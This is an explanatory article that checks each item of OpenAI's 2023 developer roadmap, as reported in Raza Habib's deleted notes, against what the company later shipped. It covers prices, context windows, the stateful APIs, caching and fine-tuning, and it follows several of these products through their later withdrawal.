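# OpenAI's 2023 roadmap as reported by Raza Habib, and what OpenAI shipped

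## What Habib reported, and how reliable the record is

In late May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met about 20 software developers in London and described what the company planned to build for them in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI sells developers access to the models behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the models. Firms that build products this way depend heavily on OpenAI's plans, because a price cut may make a product profitable and a new OpenAI feature may make it pointless.

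Raza Habib, one of the developers in the room, wrote up the session in a post titled *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*. Habib was then co-founder and chief executive of Humanloop, a London startup that helped businesses build applications on large language models. Its team joined OpenAI's competitor Anthropic in August 2025, as Humanloop (2025) announced. Habib took the post down within days of publishing it, at OpenAI's request. Copies survive, so readers can still compare what Altman reportedly told customers to expect with what OpenAI later sold them.

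### The meeting, the post and its removal

Altman was in London on an OpenAI "world tour", and Fortune (2023) reported on 24 May from his talk at University College London. He also held a smaller, closed session with developers, but none of the accounts gives its exact day. Habib wrote that it had happened "last week", and nishio (2023), a Japanese reader who kept notes on the post, dates the post to 29 May, which puts the session in the same week as the university talk.

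Later accounts often call the session an interview. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Updates*, a summary from 2 June, says Habib got the chance to "interview" Altman, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* refers to "an interview with Human Loop". But Habib described a discussion among Altman, himself and 20 other developers, in which various people in the room raised complaints and worries. In an interview, the speaker knows that the words are for publication and the interviewer can press for an exact answer, whereas Habib was taking notes on a conversation he did not control.

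The post reached Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers, on 31 May and collected 313 points there, according to Plushcap's *Humanloop on HN*. Habib had deleted the post by 2 June, and a second thread, about the removal, drew 262 points after it went up on 3 June. Nothing else about Humanloop on the forum has passed 53 points. The story reached the general press on 5 June, when Fortune published *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023), which noted that an internet archive had saved the text before the deletion.

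Habib told the New York Post later that month that someone at OpenAI had messaged him to say the company had "intended it to be off the record", and had apologised for not making this clear. He said he took the notes down "because we're close partners". The newspaper's opening line says he published the post "mistakenly", which is a little unfair, since by his account nobody had told him the material was off the record before he published it. The page where Habib first published the notes kept its title and introduction, with only the line "This content has been removed at the request of OpenAI" below them.

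### The roadmap

Most of the plans concerned GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023 and which was its most powerful model at the time. Understanding them requires a few terms. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often only parts of words, and OpenAI prices API use by the token. The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can handle in one request. Kahn explained that most GPT-4 users then had a window of 8,000 tokens. OpenAI had announced a 32,000-token version in March, but few customers had received it. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a customer's own examples, such as to teach it a house style. A stateful API stores the conversation on the provider's side, so the developer does not have to resend it. A multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text. GPUs are the type of chip on which companies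 train and run large AI models, and by Habib's account, OpenAI did not have enough of them.

Habib listed five items, four for 2023 and one for 2024:

| Date given | Item | What Habib wrote about it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cheaper and faster GPT-4 | OpenAI's top priority; it would keep working to cut API costs over time |
| 2023 | Longer context windows | Windows of up to 1 million tokens "plausible in the near future" |
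| 2023 | Fine-tuning for the latest models | Exact form to depend on what developers said they wanted |
| 2023 | A stateful API | A version that remembers the conversation, which developers then had to resend and pay for with every call |
| 2024 | Multimodality | OpenAI had demonstrated it with GPT-4; general access had to wait for more GPUs |

Habib called the roadmap "provisional", and the items on it are not equally firm. He wrote that there "will be" a stateful version of the API. On context windows, he wrote only that a million tokens was plausible, and elsewhere in the same post he gave a range of 100,000 to 1 million tokens within the year, with anything larger needing a research breakthrough. Quoting only the million makes the forecast sound bolder than it was, since a window of 100,000 tokens, about twelve times what most GPT-4 users had, would also have fallen within the range.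 For fine-tuning, he reported a promise about which models OpenAI would cover, but not about how the service would work. Multimodality depended on a supply of chips that OpenAI did not yet have.

Altman also made three remarks outside the roadmap. He did not expect plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT use other companies' software, to reach the API any time soon, and they never did. OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on its developer forum. The plugins it introduced in 2026 are for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, not the API. He said that OpenAI would release no products beyond ChatGPT, so developers need not fear competition from it, but OpenAI launched a separate video app, Sora, in September 2025. Six months later, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026)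 reported that OpenAI would shut the app down. Finally, he said that OpenAI was considering open-sourcing GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. It had not done so by August 2025, when OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) presented two other models as the company's first open-weight language models (models that anyone can download and run) since GPT-2.

### How far to trust the notes

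The surviving text is very probably what Habib published. The fullest copy is on Readwise, a service where readers save and annotate articles. Its opening paragraph matches, word for word, the introduction that stayed up on Humanloop's site. Its sentences on the GPU shortage match those that the New York Post quoted, and its passage on competing products matches the quotation in Slashdot's *OpenAI Privately Tells Developers Using Company's Tech That It Won't Compete*. The summary by Weights & Biases, written just after the post disappeared, covers the same points in the same order.

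Whether Habib reported Altman correctly is harder to establish. The notes come from one attendee, there is no transcript to check them against, and the press did not add a second witness. Kahn asked Habib and OpenAI for comment but had heard from neither when the article appeared, and he called the remarks "alleged". Habib put only two phrases in quotation marks, one about driving down "the cost of intelligence" and one about plugins. The rest is paraphrase, and in places it is hard to tell Altman's views from Habib's. In the last paragraph, for example, Habib writes that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work) is probably nearer than sceptics think, because larger models keep performing better. He does not attribute this to Altman, and it reads like his own conclusion.

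There is weak evidence that the notes are accurate. According to Habib, OpenAI complained that he had published a private conversation, and he mentioned no complaint about errors. However, a company can want a text removed for both reasons and give only the more polite one.

The remark about open-sourcing GPT-3 has better support, from an email that became public three years later. On 1 October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose building a language model "with the approximate capability of GPT-3" that would run on consumer hardware, and releasing it soon, before a competitor did. The email was an exhibit in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces it. Altman was proposing a new and smaller model, whereas Habib had him talking about GPT-3 itself and doubting that many people could host a model so large. But Altman was clearly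 considering an open release at roughly that level eight months before the London session, and Kahn mentions a separate report, by the technology publication The Information, that OpenAI was thinking of open-sourcing a model, so Habib is unlikely to have invented the remark or badly misheard it.

None of this is direct evidence about the dates in the roadmap, for which Habib is the only source. It seems fair to trust him on which subjects came up and roughly what Altman said about each, but to be more careful with exact figures and wording.

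The retellings are less reliable than the notes, most clearly on the size of future models. Habib wrote that they would "likely double or triple in size each year". In Kahn's version, the coming models would be "only two or three times bigger than GPT-4", which turns a yearly rate into a fixed limit. At Habib's rate, models would be 8 to 27 times their original size after three years. The Decoder's *Great news for Nvidia* (2023) reversed the claim, reporting that models would "no longer" double or triple each year because such growth was unsustainable. Habib had called the earlier pace unsustainable, at which OpenAI had made its models millions of times bigger within a few years.

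Later accounts also made smaller changes, some of which affect the roadmap. Anyone who checks OpenAI's record against one of these versions will judge the company on promises that Habib never reported. Habib's list was for the API, but the New York Post presented the longer context windows as an improvement to the chatbot, and Kahn described the stateful API as a memory for ChatGPT as well as for the models underneath it. Kahn also described multimodality as images going in and images coming out, while Habib had written only that OpenAI demonstrated the feature at GPT-4's launch. Gizmodo quoted Altman as saying that plugins "don't have product market fit" (that is, not enough people wanted them). Habib's sentence had exempted the browsing plugin and ended in "yet", and Kahn took the judgement to be Habib's inference rather than Altman's statement.

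### Three questions for each item

The following sections therefore start from Habib's own wording and cover, for each item on the roadmap, whether OpenAI shipped it by the date given, whether it did what Altman had described, and whether OpenAI still offers it in late 2026.

The roadmap gives years, not months, so an item for 2023 was on time if it arrived by 31 December of that year. Because the list was for the API, an item counts as having arrived when developers could use it in their own software, not when it was announced or became available only to ChatGPT users.

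The question about content matters because a product can have the right name without solving the problem it was meant to solve. For example, in the case of the stateful API, Habib recorded that developers had to resend the same conversation history with each call and pay for the same tokens again. A service that stores the conversation removes the need to resend it, but whether it lowers their bill depends on how OpenAI charges for the stored text.

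An item that shipped may no longer be available, because OpenAI often withdraws products. ChatGPT's plugins lasted about 13 months, from March 2023 to April 2024. OpenAI released its web browser, Atlas, in October 2025 and set an end date of 9 August 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026). A feature could therefore ship on time and work as Altman had described, but be withdrawn a year later, leaving developers who had built on it to rewrite their software.

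## Cheaper GPT-4 and longer context windows

OpenAI shipped most of the first two roadmap items in one model. On 6 November 2023, at its first developer conference in San Francisco, it released a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which cost less than GPT-4 and had a context window of 128,000 tokens. Developers could use the model through the API that afternoon, about eight weeks before the end of 2023, the year Habib had given. Habib had written "cheaper and faster", but the speed improvement was missing, and OpenAI gave no figure for it until the following spring.

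### The price cut

OpenAI's launch post lists separate prices per 1,000 tokens for input (what the developer sends) and output (what the model writes). GPT-4 with the 8,000-token window cost $0.03 for input and $0.06 for output, and the 32,000-token version cost twice as much. GPT-4 Turbo cost $0.01 and $0.03. Most customers had the 8,000-token version, so they paid a third of the old price for input and half for output. The few with the 32,000-token version paid a sixth of their old price for input and a quarter for output, and got a window four times as long.

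A developer's savings depended on the mix of input and output tokens. A request with 6,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, such as one to summarise a long report in a page or two, cost $0.24 on GPT-4 ($0.18 for input and $0.06 for output). The same request cost $0.09 on GPT-4 Turbo ($0.06 for input and $0.03 for output), a cut of just over 60%.

The model was still a preview, and OpenAI promised a stable version "in the coming weeks". The stable version in *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, is dated 9 April 2024. Companies that would not build on a preview had to wait until then for the lower price.

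### Prices since 2023

The table lists OpenAI's main general-purpose models from GPT-4 onwards, with each model's launch prices per million tokens and the cost of a request with 6,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

| Model | Launch | Input | Output | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (8K) | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $10 | $30 | $0.09 |
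| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 | $0.045 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | $2 | $8 | $0.02 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 | $0.018 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 | $0.025 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $2.50 | $15 | $0.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5 | $30 | $0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $5 | $30 | $0.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 | $0.11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $0.088 |

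The price fell for more than two years, until the same request cost about a fourteenth of what it had on GPT-4. The exception was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI offered as a preview from February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, more than any version of GPT-4 had cost. OpenAI withdrew it from the API that July.

Prices began to rise with GPT-5.2, which TestingCatalog (2025) lists at $1.75 and $14. That was 40% more than GPT-5, and OpenAI justified the increase by the model's better reasoning and longer window, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. ChangeRadar's *OpenAI*, a page that tracks the company's prices, lists GPT-5.5 at double the rates of GPT-5.4, released only seven weeks earlier. GPT-6 Astra doubled the input price again. In late summer 2026, OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Sol to a promotional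 $4 and $20, the first price drop at the top of its range since GPT-5. OpenAI's November price list puts GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra. The request now costs $0.088 on OpenAI's best model, almost exactly what it cost on GPT-4 Turbo three years earlier.

Some of the rise depends on which model counts as the flagship. Sol was OpenAI's top tier in July 2026. In September OpenAI added a more expensive tier, Astra, above it, and the Sol line became cheaper. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 and $10, is half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Our example request costs $0.022 on GPT-6.2 Sol, close to the GPT-5 price. OpenAI described its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, as having "near-Astra performance".

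The token price also doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses. GPT-4 began writing its answer immediately, but GPT-5 and its successors can first generate reasoning tokens, which OpenAI bills as output even though the developer does not see them. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and the same short request to GPT-6.2 Astra cost 11.55 cents at the "high" effort setting and 88.71 cents at the maximum. At $40 per million output tokens, that is roughly 2,900 tokens and 22,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra has a higher list price, but its maximum-effort drawing cost 63.21 cents. Single drawings are weak evidence about which model is cheaper in general, but they show that a developer can no longer calculate a bill from the length of the answer.

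### The price of a fixed level of ability

A developer who was satisfied with GPT-4's abilities in 2023 does not need Astra and can use the cheapest model that does the same work. In March 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated how fast the price of matching a given level of performance was falling. It tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a fixed score on each of several benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. For the other benchmarks and scores, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900. Epoch used prices per token, so its figures do not account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

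OpenAI has a more recent figure that does include them, though only for the step from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came eleven weeks later. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the newer model scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks with many stages, at less than a third of the cost. The 20% cut in the main token prices explains only a small part of that drop in cost. The rest presumably comes from shorter outputs, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions, and from a 60% cut in the price of input that the model has recently processed.

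GPT-6 Luna, at the bottom of the range, came out in September 2026 at $0.10 and $0.50, according to OpenAI. The request that cost $0.24 on GPT-4 costs $0.0011 on Luna, about 220 times less. Luna is a fair comparison because OpenAI recommends it to developers as the replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are both later and better models than GPT-4.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to go on cutting costs therefore depends on how cost is measured. The best model it sells has become much more expensive per token since GPT-5. But Habib put the phrase "the cost of intelligence" in quotation marks, and that seems closer to the price of a given ability, which has fallen enormously.

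### Faster

The launch post for GPT-4 Turbo gives no speed figure. Altman explained at the conference that OpenAI had to choose between cost and speed and had put cost first; "we're working on speed next", as TechRepublic's *OpenAI DevDay* (2023) quoted him. The business analyst Ben Thompson approved of that order in Stratechery's *The OpenAI Keynote*. By Altman's account, then, the speed half of the "top priority" was unfinished in November. OpenAI first claimed a definite speed gain in May 2024, when it launched GPT-4o as twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo and half the price.

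Since then OpenAI has sometimes made a model faster for everyone. In February 2026 it sped up GPT-5.2 by about 40% without changing the model, according to its *Changelog*. More often it now charges extra for speed. In July 2026 it introduced Fast mode, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price. In August it announced Ultrafast mode, which is up to 14 times faster than standard for the same model. On GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. At the lower rate, the example request costs $0.26, slightly more than it did with GPT-4 in 2023. Customers who can wait up to eight hours pay 40% less than the standard rate, or about $0.05 for the same request.

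### Why long windows are expensive

Habib reported that context windows would reach 100,000 to 1 million tokens within the year, and that going beyond that would require a research breakthrough. The expected barrier comes from attention, the step in which a model such as GPT-4 relates the tokens of a text to one another.

For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with the key of every earlier token, and the resulting scores determine how much of each earlier token's value goes into the model's representation of the current token. This lets the model connect "it" with a noun three pages back. A text of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2 comparisons, and the model repeats the full set in each of several parallel "heads" in every layer. One set is 32 million comparisons for 8,000 tokens and 8.2 billion for 128,000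 tokens, so a text 16 times longer needs 16² = 256 times as many comparisons.

The total computation grows by less than that, because a model does much of its work on each token separately, and that work grows only in proportion to the length. For a standard model, the work per layer is roughly proportional to *n*(12*d* + *n*), where *d* is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent a token. The quadratic part therefore dominates only in very long texts. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width, but GPT-3's was 12,288. At that width, going from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens multiplies the total by about 28.

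Longer contexts also need more memory, for two reasons. First, if the chip stores the full table of scores before using it, the table also grows with the square of the length. At two bytes per score, one head's table takes 128 megabytes for 8,000 tokens and 33 gigabytes for 128,000. GPUs in 2023 typically had 80 gigabytes of memory. Second, the model must keep the keys and values of all the earlier tokens in memory while it writes its answer. This storage grows only in proportion to the length, but in a model with GPT-3's dimensions it would still be about 38 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens and 600 for 128,000. Newer designs shrink it by letting heads share keys and values.

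FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, removes the first of these memory problems. It divides the table into blocks small enough for the fast memory on the chip, uses the scores in each block immediately, and discards them, keeping running totals so that the result is unchanged. The chip never stores the full table, so the extra memory grows in proportion to the length. The method is also several times faster, because standard attention spends much of its time moving the table to and from slower memory. But it makes just as many comparisons, and it does not shrink the store of keys and values. A window of a million tokens still needs more than 15,000 times as many comparisons as a window of 8,000.

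### From 8,000 tokens to a million

GPT-4 Turbo's context window of 128,000 tokens, more than 300 pages of text by OpenAI's estimate, was near the bottom of Habib's range. It was a bigger advance for OpenAI than for the industry, since Anthropic had offered a version of its model Claude with 100,000 tokens, the lower end of the range, since 11 May 2023, about two weeks before Altman met the developers in London.

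OpenAI didn't reach the upper end until April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 with a context window of just over a million tokens. Google had offered a million-token window in a limited preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, six weeks after the end of 2023. The remark that a million was "plausible in the near future" was therefore right about the technology but somewhat optimistic about how soon OpenAI would sell it.

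The context windows of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 then dropped to 400,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4 returned to a million in March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same limits, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). The largest window on OpenAI's flagship models has hardly changed in nineteen months, after growing about thirtyfold, from 32,000 tokens, in the previous two years.

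The second half of the claim, that going past a million tokens would take a breakthrough, was too pessimistic as a prediction about the field. Google opened a 2-million-token window to all developers in June 2024, about a year after the London meeting, and its researchers reported that Gemini 1.5 could find facts in inputs of up to 10 million tokens. Google has not explained its method in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether it was a breakthrough. In April 2025 Meta advertised a 10-million-token window for Llama 4 Scout, a model that anyone can download, though it had trained the model on texts of at most 256,000 tokens and was relying on it to handle longer ones. OpenAI's plateau may reflect the need for a breakthrough, but cost or a lack of demand could explain it just as well.

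OpenAI charged GPT-4.1 customers the same rate per token at any length. On GPT-6 Astra, a request with more than 272,000 input tokens is charged double the usual input rate and 1.5 times the usual output rate for all of its tokens. A request with 272,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs $2.77, and adding another thousand input tokens raises that to about $5.54. Filling the input limit costs around $18.50. The surcharge would make sense if each additional token costs more to process than the last, but OpenAI has not given that as its reason.

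### How well the models use long inputs

A model that accepts a long text may still miss much of it. Shortly after GPT-4 Turbo launched, the developer Greg Kamradt tested it by hiding an out-of-place sentence at different depths in a collection of essays and asking about it. The answers became unreliable above about 73,000 tokens, just over half of the new window, mainly when the sentence was in the first half of the text but not at the very beginning.

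OpenAI later made a harder test, MRCR, and published it with GPT-4.1. The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing. Several requests are identical, such as repeated requests for a poem about tapirs, but each gets a different reply. At the end, the model has to reproduce a particular one, such as the third tapir poem, word for word. To do this, it must find the poems on that topic, tell them apart despite their similarity, and keep track of their order. The score measures how closely the model's text matches the original.

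GPT-4.1 scored 46% with two identical requests and inputs of up to a million tokens. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra, on the version with eight identical requests, scored 100% for inputs between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3% for inputs between 512,000 and a million. In under a year and a half, OpenAI's models went from accepting long inputs but not using them dependably to being able to find almost anything in them. The score is not a general measure of understanding at that length, because copying out a passage is easier than, say, checking a large body of code for contradictions, where the model must combine many passages without knowing in advance which ones matter.

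### The end of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo

Neither of the models in the original promise is still available. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in the API on 23 October, and it repeated the date in its *Deprecation notice* on its developer forum. Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* four days after that date that both had gone, and by 18 November neither was on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. It is less clear exactly when OpenAI shut down the first Turbo preview, from the November 2023 conference, because its schedule lists that model both among those shut down on 26 March 2026 and among those due to go in October.

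GPT-4 had lasted about three years and seven months in the API, which is long by OpenAI's present standards. OpenAI will remove GPT-5 from the API on 11 December 2026, after sixteen months, and GPT-4.1, its first model with a million-token window, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI later named GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, as the replacement for both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. At Sol's launch price, the example request costs $0.06, a quarter of the GPT-4 price and two thirds of the Turbo price, not counting any reasoning tokens.

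## The stateful API, fine-tuning and image input

OpenAI released its first stateful API on 6 November 2023, the same day as GPT-4 Turbo. Until then, anyone building a chatbot on its models used Chat Completions, which keeps nothing between requests, so they had to resend the conversation history each time and pay for the same tokens again. Habib had described both as burdens in *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*.

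With the new Assistants API, developers no longer had to resend earlier messages. A developer created a "thread", a list of messages stored on OpenAI's servers, and then sent only each new message. To get a reply, the developer started a "run", in which OpenAI passed the thread to the model. OpenAI described threads as "persistent and infinitely long". That was true of the storage, but GPT-4 Turbo could still read only 128,000 tokens at once, so OpenAI had to omit parts of very long threads. Developers no longer had to write the code that chose which parts to omit. The API was a beta, but all developers could use it that day, so OpenAI met the 2023 date.

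Developers still paid for the conversation history when OpenAI stored it, because a model has to process the whole history to write its next reply, wherever the text is stored. In its guide to the Responses API, which later replaced Assistants, OpenAI states that it bills all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses as input, even when the developer sends only a reference to the previous response. Some developers had expected otherwise. In the forum thread *Responses API vs Completions*, one of them compared the two methods and found almost the same number of input tokens for both. Another replied that the newer one was "just a bit more convenient".

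### What a long conversation costs

Suppose a conversation has 20 turns and each turn adds 500 tokens to the input (the model's last reply and the user's next question). OpenAI bills 500 input tokens for the first turn, 1,000 for the second and 10,000 for the twentieth. The total is 500 × (1 + 2 + ... + 20) = 500 × 210 = 105,000 tokens, of which only 10,000 are new. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of $10 per million, the input costs $1.05. It would cost $0.10 if OpenAI charged for each token once. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so a conversation of 40 turns comes to 410,000 tokens, almost four times as many.

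OpenAI began to reduce this charge on 1 October 2024, when it introduced prompt caching. It now keeps the attention keys and values of processed text for a while. If the next request begins with the same text, the model reuses them and computes only what is new. The matching text has to run unbroken from the start of the request, because a token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it. Caching works well for conversations, since each request normally repeats the previous one and adds something at the end.

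Caching does not require a stateful API, and developers who resend the whole history with each call get the same discount as those who let OpenAI store it. Caching, which reduced the repeated charge, was a separate feature that arrived eleven months after threads.

On GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens for cached input, a tenth of the normal price, and $12.50 per million for writing new tokens to the cache, 1.25 times the normal price. If every repeated token in the example is a cache hit, the 95,000 repeated tokens cost as much as 9,500 full-price tokens and the 10,000 new ones as much as 12,500, for a total of 22,000.

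| Billing of the 20-turn conversation | Equivalent in full-price tokens | Input cost on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No caching | 105,000 | $1.05 |
| Caching, every repeated token a hit | 22,000 | $0.22 |
| Caching, with the minimum length | 23,350 | $0.23 |
| Each token charged once | 10,000 | $0.10 |

The third row takes into account the rule in OpenAI's caching guide that only texts of at least 1,024 tokens can be cached. The first two turns of the example are too short, so nothing is reused until the fourth turn. Cached tokens cost a twentieth of the normal price on GPT-6.2 Astra, a larger discount that lowers the ideal figure from 22,000 to 17,250.

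The time limit matters more than the minimum length. By default, OpenAI guarantees the cached price for only 30 minutes after the last use. If the user in the example continues within that time, the twenty-first turn costs the equivalent of 1,625 tokens. If the user returns the next morning and the cache has expired, OpenAI processes all 10,500 tokens and writes them to the cache again, and the turn costs the equivalent of 13,125 tokens, about eight times as much. Since 20 October 2026, developers have been able to pay 2.5 times the normal input price for a 12-hour cache. With that setting, the 20-turn conversation costs the equivalent of 34,500 tokens, about a third of the uncached price.

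A developer can also lose the discount by editing the history. Summarising old messages, a common way to keep a conversation short, changes the text near the beginning, so nothing after the change can match the cached text. In July 2026 developers complained in *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes* that GPT-5.6 reused a cached text only when a new request contained all of it, not when two requests had just the same opening. That hurts an application that sends many different questions about one document more than a conversation that only grows.

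Habib had written only that a version of the API would remember the conversation, and OpenAI shipped that. The complaint was also about paying for the same tokens again. OpenAI addressed that later and still only in part, although the cost falls by nearly 80% in the ideal case.

### The end of the Assistants API

On 11 March 2025 OpenAI released the Responses API to replace Assistants, its first stateful API, and announced that Assistants would probably close in 2026. With Responses, a developer continues a conversation by passing the previous response's ID. OpenAI stores each response for 30 days by default, but developers can turn this off.

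A customer who returned after two months would have found that history gone. On 20 August 2025 OpenAI added the Conversations API, which works with Responses and has no 30-day limit. A conversation can also hold more than a thread could, including the model's calls to outside tools and their results. Six days later OpenAI gave users of the Assistants API a year's notice. According to OpenAI's changelog, it shut the service down on 26 August 2026, two years and nine months after launch.

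OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* includes code for copying old threads into the new system's conversations, but the call that retrieves the threads' messages stopped working at the shutdown. OpenAI now tells developers who had not migrated by then to use the messages stored by their own applications. Developers who accepted the original offer to let OpenAI handle storage may have no such copy.

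The guide also advised developers to turn each "assistant", a saved bundle of instructions and tools, into a reusable "prompt". In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down reusable prompts too, on 30 November. Developers who had followed the advice had to move their instructions again, this time into their own code.

The newest stateful service is the Agents API, which OpenAI opened as a public beta on 10 September 2026, two weeks after Assistants closed. It keeps sessions going for hours or days while a model works on a task, and automatically condenses the earlier part of a session when the session nears the context limit. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), developers pay for the tokens and tools their agents use, but not for the service itself. OpenAI therefore still offers a stateful API in late 2026, but software written for the 2023 version no longer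 runs without changes.

### Why fine-tuning was expensive

Habib reported that OpenAI would extend fine-tuning to its latest models in 2023. At the time, customers could fine-tune only older models from the GPT-3 family. He attributed this limit partly to the shortage of GPUs, and added that OpenAI did not yet use efficient methods such as LoRA, so fine-tuning took a lot of computation "to run and manage".

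LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a fine-tuning method that Edward Hu and colleagues published in 2021. Most of a language model consists of weight matrices, large tables of numbers by which the model multiplies its representation of each token. In a model as wide as GPT-3, a square matrix has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA leaves the original matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*. *B* has 12,288 rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 12,288 columns, where *r* is called the rank. At rank 8, *B* and *A* together contain 2 × 8 × 12,288 = 196,608 numbers, 768 times fewer than *W*.

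At rank 8, this kind of correction can change the matrix's output in only eight independent directions, but that is often enough to teach a model a format or a tone.

LoRA saves memory during training because it adjusts fewer numbers, and the computer must store several extra values for each one it adjusts. It saves less computation, because each training example must still pass through the whole model. The larger benefit for a company like OpenAI comes after training, when it can run one copy of the original model for many customers and add each customer's small matrices when a request comes in. A fully fine-tuned model is a separate copy that needs its own GPUs, even if its owner sends only ten requests a day.

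OpenAI's price changes would fit a switch to LoRA. Before November 2023, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo cost eight times as much per token as the ordinary model. On 6 November, OpenAI reduced that to three times. But OpenAI did not explain the cut, which may have had nothing to do with LoRA.

### Which models developers could fine-tune

In August 2023 OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper model below GPT-4. In November it announced an "experimental access program" for fine-tuning GPT-4, and developers already fine-tuning GPT-3.5 could apply. It also offered to train custom versions of GPT-4 with selected organisations, but this was for customers with billions of tokens of their own data, and OpenAI called it expensive. The roadmap item was only half finished at the end of 2023, because most developers still could not fine-tune OpenAI's best model.

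Habib reported in May that a shortage of GPUs was holding back fine-tuning. In November, OpenAI gave a different reason for limiting access to GPT-4 fine-tuning. It said early results suggested that fine-tuning improved GPT-4 much less than it improved GPT-3.5, and that a meaningful gain would take more work. The two explanations could both be true, since a company short of GPUs has good reason not to use them on a service that does little for its customers. But more GPUs alone would not have fixed the problem OpenAI described in November.

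OpenAI first opened fine-tuning of a flagship model to all API customers on 20 August 2024, with GPT-4o, nearly eight months after the end of 2023. Willison wrote that autumn that OpenAI had "practically been begging people to try it out", with generous free allowances. In October, OpenAI added fine-tuning on images. GPT-4.1 could be fine-tuned from the day it came out in April 2025, which is the closest OpenAI came to what Habib had reported.

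On 7 May 2025 OpenAI added reinforcement fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, the customer supplies example answers and training makes the model imitate them. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing a good one. OpenAI offered it for o4-mini, a small reasoning model, at $100 per hour of training.

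OpenAI then stopped adding models to the list. A year later, according to a developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, customers could use only the GPT-4.1 family for ordinary fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. By then OpenAI had released several generations of GPT-5.

### The wind-down

On 7 May 2026, exactly a year after launching reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI announced that it was closing the service. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access at once. On 2 July OpenAI also shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a training job.

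Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI shuts down their base models. OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for 23 October 2026. On 14 January 2027, it plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their "mini" versions and all models fine-tuned from them. A model fine-tuned in early January 2027 would therefore work for less than two weeks, unless its owner can arrange dedicated capacity with OpenAI's sales team.

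OpenAI dates its notice for these models to 14 October 2026, three months before the shutdown. On the same page, it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule, and it mentions no such concern here. In May, one developer on the forum had reassured another that there would be six months' warning.

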